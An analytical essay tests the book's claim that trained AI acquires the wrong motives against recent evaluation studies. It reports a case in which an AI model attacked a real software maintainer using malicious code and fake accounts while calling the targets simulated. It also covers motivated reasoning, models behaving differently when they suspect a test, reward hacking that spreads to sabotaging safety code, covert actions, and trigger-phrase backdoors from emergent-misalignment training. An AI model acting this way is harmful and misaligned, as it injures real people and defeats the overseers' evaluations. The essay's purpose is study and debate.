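In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares put motivation near the centre of their case. The book concludes that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). *Resources for Chapter 4*, part of the book's online supplement, lists the questions covered in the fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For". They include why an AI trained to be helpful would end up wanting the wrong things, why training wouldn't fix this, and how gradient descent differs from natural selection. The list separately includes the question of what would be so bad about an AI with strange preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares thus recognize that they need one argument that an AI would have the wrong preferences and another that this would lead to disaster.

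On another page of the supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers can make an AI seem friendly in situations like those in its training. But they write that "a predictor of birds does not become a bird", and that whatever makes an AI seem friendly probably won't make it deeply friendly. They especially doubt that the friendliness would last once the AI matures, invents new technology and creates new options for itself.

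The comparison with birds is right about pure prediction. A program that forecasts where geese will fly has no urge to migrate. But developers also train language models to act, and if engineers trained a machine to fly, it would really fly, even if it worked nothing like a goose. Turner's demand for evidence also applies here. The remark about new options is more persuasive, because a habit of friendliness learned in conversations might not carry over to situations unlike any conversation. It also returns to the idea that an AI's preferences and ours diverge as the AI gets better at finding unusual outcomes.

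The chapter also suggests that training may be chaotic, so two attempts to produce the same AI could yield different preferences. Supporters of the book picture the training data as a shape and the AI as a larger shape that grows to cover it. They argue that many larger shapes would cover the same data, so people shouldn't expect to get the one they had in mind. A critic replied that this picture leaves out the most important fact about neural networks, which is that training favours simple functions among those that fit the data.

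Many functions can fit the same training data, but this doesn't show that the result of training is unpredictable. For example, the line y = 2x passes through the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and so does the curve y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). At x = 10 the line gives 20 and the curve gives 524. Infinitely many other curves fit the same three points, but a method that prefers simple functions will choose the line. As the critic said, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to explain why the *simplest* function that fits the training data should be a misaligned one. Hubinger tries to explain this by comparing pointers, though he says part of his argument could favor either conclusion.

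The same critic also raised an objection from Christiano. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection, but selective breeding may be a better comparison, since breeders choose the traits they want and often get them. The critic found no answer to this in the chapter's supplement. One reply in the discussion that followed was that dog breeders start with an animal whose basic character people already know and change it in small steps. AI developers have no such starting point.

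The critic still thought training compared well with breeding. A breeder who keeps the best of eight puppies makes a 3-bit choice each generation, or 150 bits over fifty generations, whereas developers can specify billions of examples of what a network should do in a given situation. This gives developers more control, but only over situations they think to include and can judge correctly. Christiano's comparison weakens the argument from evolution, because no one was directing evolution toward a particular motive, but it doesn't establish that we could trust an animal bred for good behaviour with unlimited power.

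Lawfare, a website about law and national security, observed in its review of the book that AI had changed a great deal since 2022 while Yudkowsky's pessimism had stayed the same. Barnett's objection has also moved from history to evidence. He wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists it among the critiques, alongside Carlsmith's essay on how human-like an AI's motives need to be and a short review by MacAskill.

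A theory about superintelligence can be true even if present systems can't test it, and keeping a forecast unchanged is not a mistake if nothing relevant has happened. But if bad behaviour by a model counts as evidence of bad motives, good behaviour has to count as some evidence against them, unless there is a specific reason to think the model is pretending. Kovarik said he would become more hopeful if developers could make language models that nobody could trick into breaking their rules, without relying on separate filters for inputs and outputs.

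## Do current models act on the values they can state?

In July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a security test, and researchers later checked whether it could tell that this was wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was measuring the model's hacking ability by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.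 The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

This looks a little like the old stories about genies, but Mythos 5 wasn't following a hand-written objective, and it could discuss the interests of strangers well.

### Replaying the attack

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had honestly misunderstood the situation, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). On long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code,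 replaced misleading words, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue, with a second program simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the target.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But the additions did not make it attack less often. With the full 16, it continued in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25.

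The model's answers show that it could judge correctly, so this was not a failure of specification. But its judgment didn't control its actions, and MIRI's defenders say they were always worried about that gap. Barnett's side can fairly reply that a plain prohibition stopped 22 of the 25 runs, so the model responded to what people wanted. However, it responded much more to an order than to information that it was about to hurt somebody, which suggests obedience more than concern for the maintainer.

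The experiment has several limits. A model that answers correctly when asked about harm may not consider harm unprompted. Across the models that attacked, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The results also depended on how the question was worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three. Because the replays began in the middle of an attack, they mainly measured whether a model would stop attacking, rather than whether it would start.

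### Reasons to carry on

Järviniemi and colleagues also looked at why Mythos 5 so often concluded that the maintainer was simulated. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument from models, and all 15 supported that conclusion. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was artificial, although many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued that a responsible exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be one. Mythos 5 gave invalid arguments more often than the other models, including less capable ones. It also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated as it got further into the task, though the evidence didn't support this.

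The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its tasks. Their evidence about the cause is indirect because they lacked detailed information about the training.

If they are right, Bensinger's claim that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad preferences needs a qualification. A false belief can survive training if it helps a model earn reward, and believing that nobody will get hurt removes a reason to stop. An AI could then know that it shouldn't harm strangers and still harm them because it had persuaded itself that no strangers were involved.

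### Did newer models behave better?

To see whether the incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 100 simulated security exercises. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and looked at the reasons models wrote down for not going through with an attack.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
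|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
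| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low attack rate doesn't always mean good values. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mainly because it ran into practical obstacles. Mythos 5.1 delivered an attack in only about one run in 300, but when replays started it in the middle of an attack, it often continued. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the replays also counted preparations for an attack. Still, a model that rarely starts something harmful may continue it once it's under way.

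Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better. They were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about this. Results also depend on the setting. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

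GPT-6 Astra may have attacked more readily than it would have on the real internet, because in 89% of runs it wrote, correctly, that the results it was getting were fabricated. But Mythos 5 had also said its targets were simulated, when they were real. In Anthropic's security tests, a configuration error connected Claude to the open internet after its instructions had described a simulation without internet access. A model willing to attack simulated people is therefore dangerous whenever it, or the people instructing it, mistake real people for simulated ones.

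The evidence about other kinds of misconduct is more encouraging. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. Sabotage would have suggested that a model had an aim of its own, whereas Mythos 5's attack served the task people had given it. Together, the results better fit an AI that is too determined to finish its work than one with a secret plan, though the two studies tested different models.

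### Small changes in training, large changes in conduct

None of these models uses a written utility function, so any fragility in their conduct must have another source, possibly their training. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The examples contained no discussion of ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. These included dangerous advice and claims that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

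The effect depended on the apparent reason for writing insecure code. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same kind of code didn't make the model broadly misaligned. In another version of the examples, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase could have missed the problem. The effect was weaker in most of the other models the researchers tried.

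The experiment is evidence that trained conduct can be fragile, which is different from value fragility. It shows that a small, narrow fault in training can affect a model's conduct far beyond the subject it was trained on, even if no one gives it a bad objective to maximize.

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagined removing one value and leaving the others in place. In GPT-4o, the disposition to write secure code seems to have been connected to many other kinds of good behaviour, so that changing it changed them too. Yudkowsky wrote on X that the result was possibly the best AI news of 2025 up to that point, because it suggested that training was tangling good things together. If so, optimists can argue that training may be less likely to remove a single value, such as boredom or honesty, and leave the rest intact. However, the same connections would also let one mistake in training do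 more damage.

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation. The researchers tried to train models to give bad advice in only one area, such as medicine, and found that they had to add a penalty for changing behaviour elsewhere. Becoming bad in general took a smaller change to the network and fitted the training data more efficiently. This resembles Hubinger's point about short pointers, since training apparently found a general disposition more easily than an exception for a single subject.

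### How easily can developers reverse it?

In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found patterns of activity inside the network that corresponded to kinds of character. One of them, which they called a "toxic persona", was especially active in the misaligned models. Strengthening it made a normal model behave badly, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour, although it had taken thousands of examples to make the model misaligned.

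If this is typical, Yudkowsky's phone number is a poor comparison for trained values, because a model that has gone wrong can recover roughly the right values without anyone specifying every detail again. The good disposition was still available in the network, and a little training brought it back. However, the researchers knew something was wrong and could freely retrain the model. They also judged the repair by the model's behaviour on their tests.

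Safety training can appear to have fixed a model's misconduct when it has fixed it only in some settings. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on some of Anthropic's real programming environments. Once it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chats made it behave well in conversation, but some of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent.

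Mythos 5's answers were also better than its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have generalized less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, the developers may simply have taught good conduct in the wrong settings. That would be a motivation problem, but a more ordinary one than an AI that hides its goals and waits for a chance to pursue them.

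MacDiarmid and colleagues also prevented most of the spread from cheating to broader misalignment by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but as with the computer security class, permission changed what the behaviour implied about the model's character.

### Does good conduct spread as widely?

If bad examples can change a model's whole character, good principles might too. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies partly on this idea. It mostly gives reasons for how Claude should act instead of listing rules, in the hope that the model will apply those reasons to new situations.

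Anthropic changes many things between one model and the next, so comparing its models can't isolate the effect of the constitution. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI deception. The researchers trained two OpenAI models to consult written principles against covert action before they acted. On 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, o3's rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from users, fell from 13% to 0.4%. So training on stated principles improved conduct on unfamiliar tasks.

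The result is favourable evidence about the models' motives, but it has the same complication as AISI's tests. After training, the models more often recognized that they were being evaluated. When the researchers manipulated the models' written reasoning, awareness of being tested reduced covert actions and removing that awareness increased them, so better motives can't account for all of the improvement. A rate of 0.4% would also mean about four covert actions in every thousand attempts.

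Another approach is to teach models about good conduct much earlier. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Adding documents about AIs that behaved well reduced the models' score for misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about AIs that behaved badly made them worse. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The models were small, and choosing well in a described scenario is much easier than behaving well throughout a long task, so the experiment doesn't show whether such training would have stopped Mythos 5.

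In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to act consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it, and to "behave as if the consequences may be real". A model that reliably did this would have left the maintainer alone even if it wrongly believed that the maintainer was simulated.

It is unclear how far Anthropic's newer models meet this standard. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), examines the company's report on Mythos 5.2. Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic's investigators found that in 43% of test transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. Cheema complained that Anthropic had given little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This influence is the kind of inconsistency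 that the principle is supposed to prevent, though it needn't mean that the model behaves worse in real use.

### A wrong goal or a hot mess?

A model can fail by steadily pursuing the wrong thing, or by doing different things on different attempts. The classic argument is mostly about the first kind of failure, since a machine has to stay on course to fill the universe with paperclips. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), working with Anthropic in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much each kind contributes. They gave models the same question many times and split the error into two parts:

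error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter. An archer whose arrows all land ten centimetres left of the centre has an incoherence of 0, and one whose arrows scatter evenly around the centre has an incoherence of 1.

Hägele and colleagues found that models became more incoherent the longer they reasoned on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Larger models were usually more consistent on easy problems, but on the hardest ones they were often no more consistent, and sometimes less. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimizer. As the networks got bigger, they learned what to aim at faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. The researchers suggest that failures of future AIs may resemble industrial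 accidents more than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal.

That would weaken the fragility argument, which depends on strong and sustained optimization. But a model's steady errors aren't necessarily harmless just because scatter makes up a growing share of its total error. Suppose a model's squared bias falls from 16 to 1 and its variance from 4 to 3. Its incoherence rises from 20% to 75%, even though both kinds of error have shrunk, and the model is still biased. Most of the tasks also had known correct answers, and getting a physics question wrong in several different ways is weak evidence that an AI would be inconsistent in what it wants.

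The same measure gives a mixed picture of Mythos 5. If a model attacks with probability p, and the right choice is never to attack, then:

bias² = p², variance = p(1 − p), incoherence = 1 − p

In the replays with 16 additions, Mythos 5 attacked every time, so its incoherence was 0. When the summary also told it not to attack, it still attacked 12% of the time, and its incoherence was 88%. The first result looks like steady pursuit of a goal, at least over the length of a task, and the second looks like an occasional lapse. But for a choice like this, any rare failure counts as incoherent, however much harm it does. Someone worried about catastrophe has to care about both kinds of failure, because an AI needs to seize power only once.

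### Would stronger models behave the same way?

Newer Anthropic models attacked less in AISI's exercises, but the attack rate of OpenAI's models rose from zero with GPT-5.5 to 7% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% with GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues think greater ability may explain part of the increase, because mainly practical obstacles stopped GPT-5.5, and a more capable model can get past them. In Yudkowsky's fable about smiles, the AI's harmful behavior likewise appears once it is capable enough.

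Tests may also become less informative as models get better at recognizing them. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, suspecting tests more often will improve its results without making it safer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the models it covers. But it lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale.

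Bad results don't necessarily carry over to later models either. Mythos 5 shows that a model can state a value and fail to act on it, but better training may have removed this fault from its successors, and developers can now include long agentic tasks in their safety training. An AI that reasoned more carefully might also notice that its excuses were circular.

The claim about extreme optimization is the hardest to test. Mythos 5 could send code to a stranger and wait for an answer, but nobody has seen what a model with nearly human values would do if it could rearrange everything within reach. Yudkowsky expected a small error to become fatal in that case. Current models can show whether training produces reliable motives in situations people can set up, and the evidence on that is mixed.
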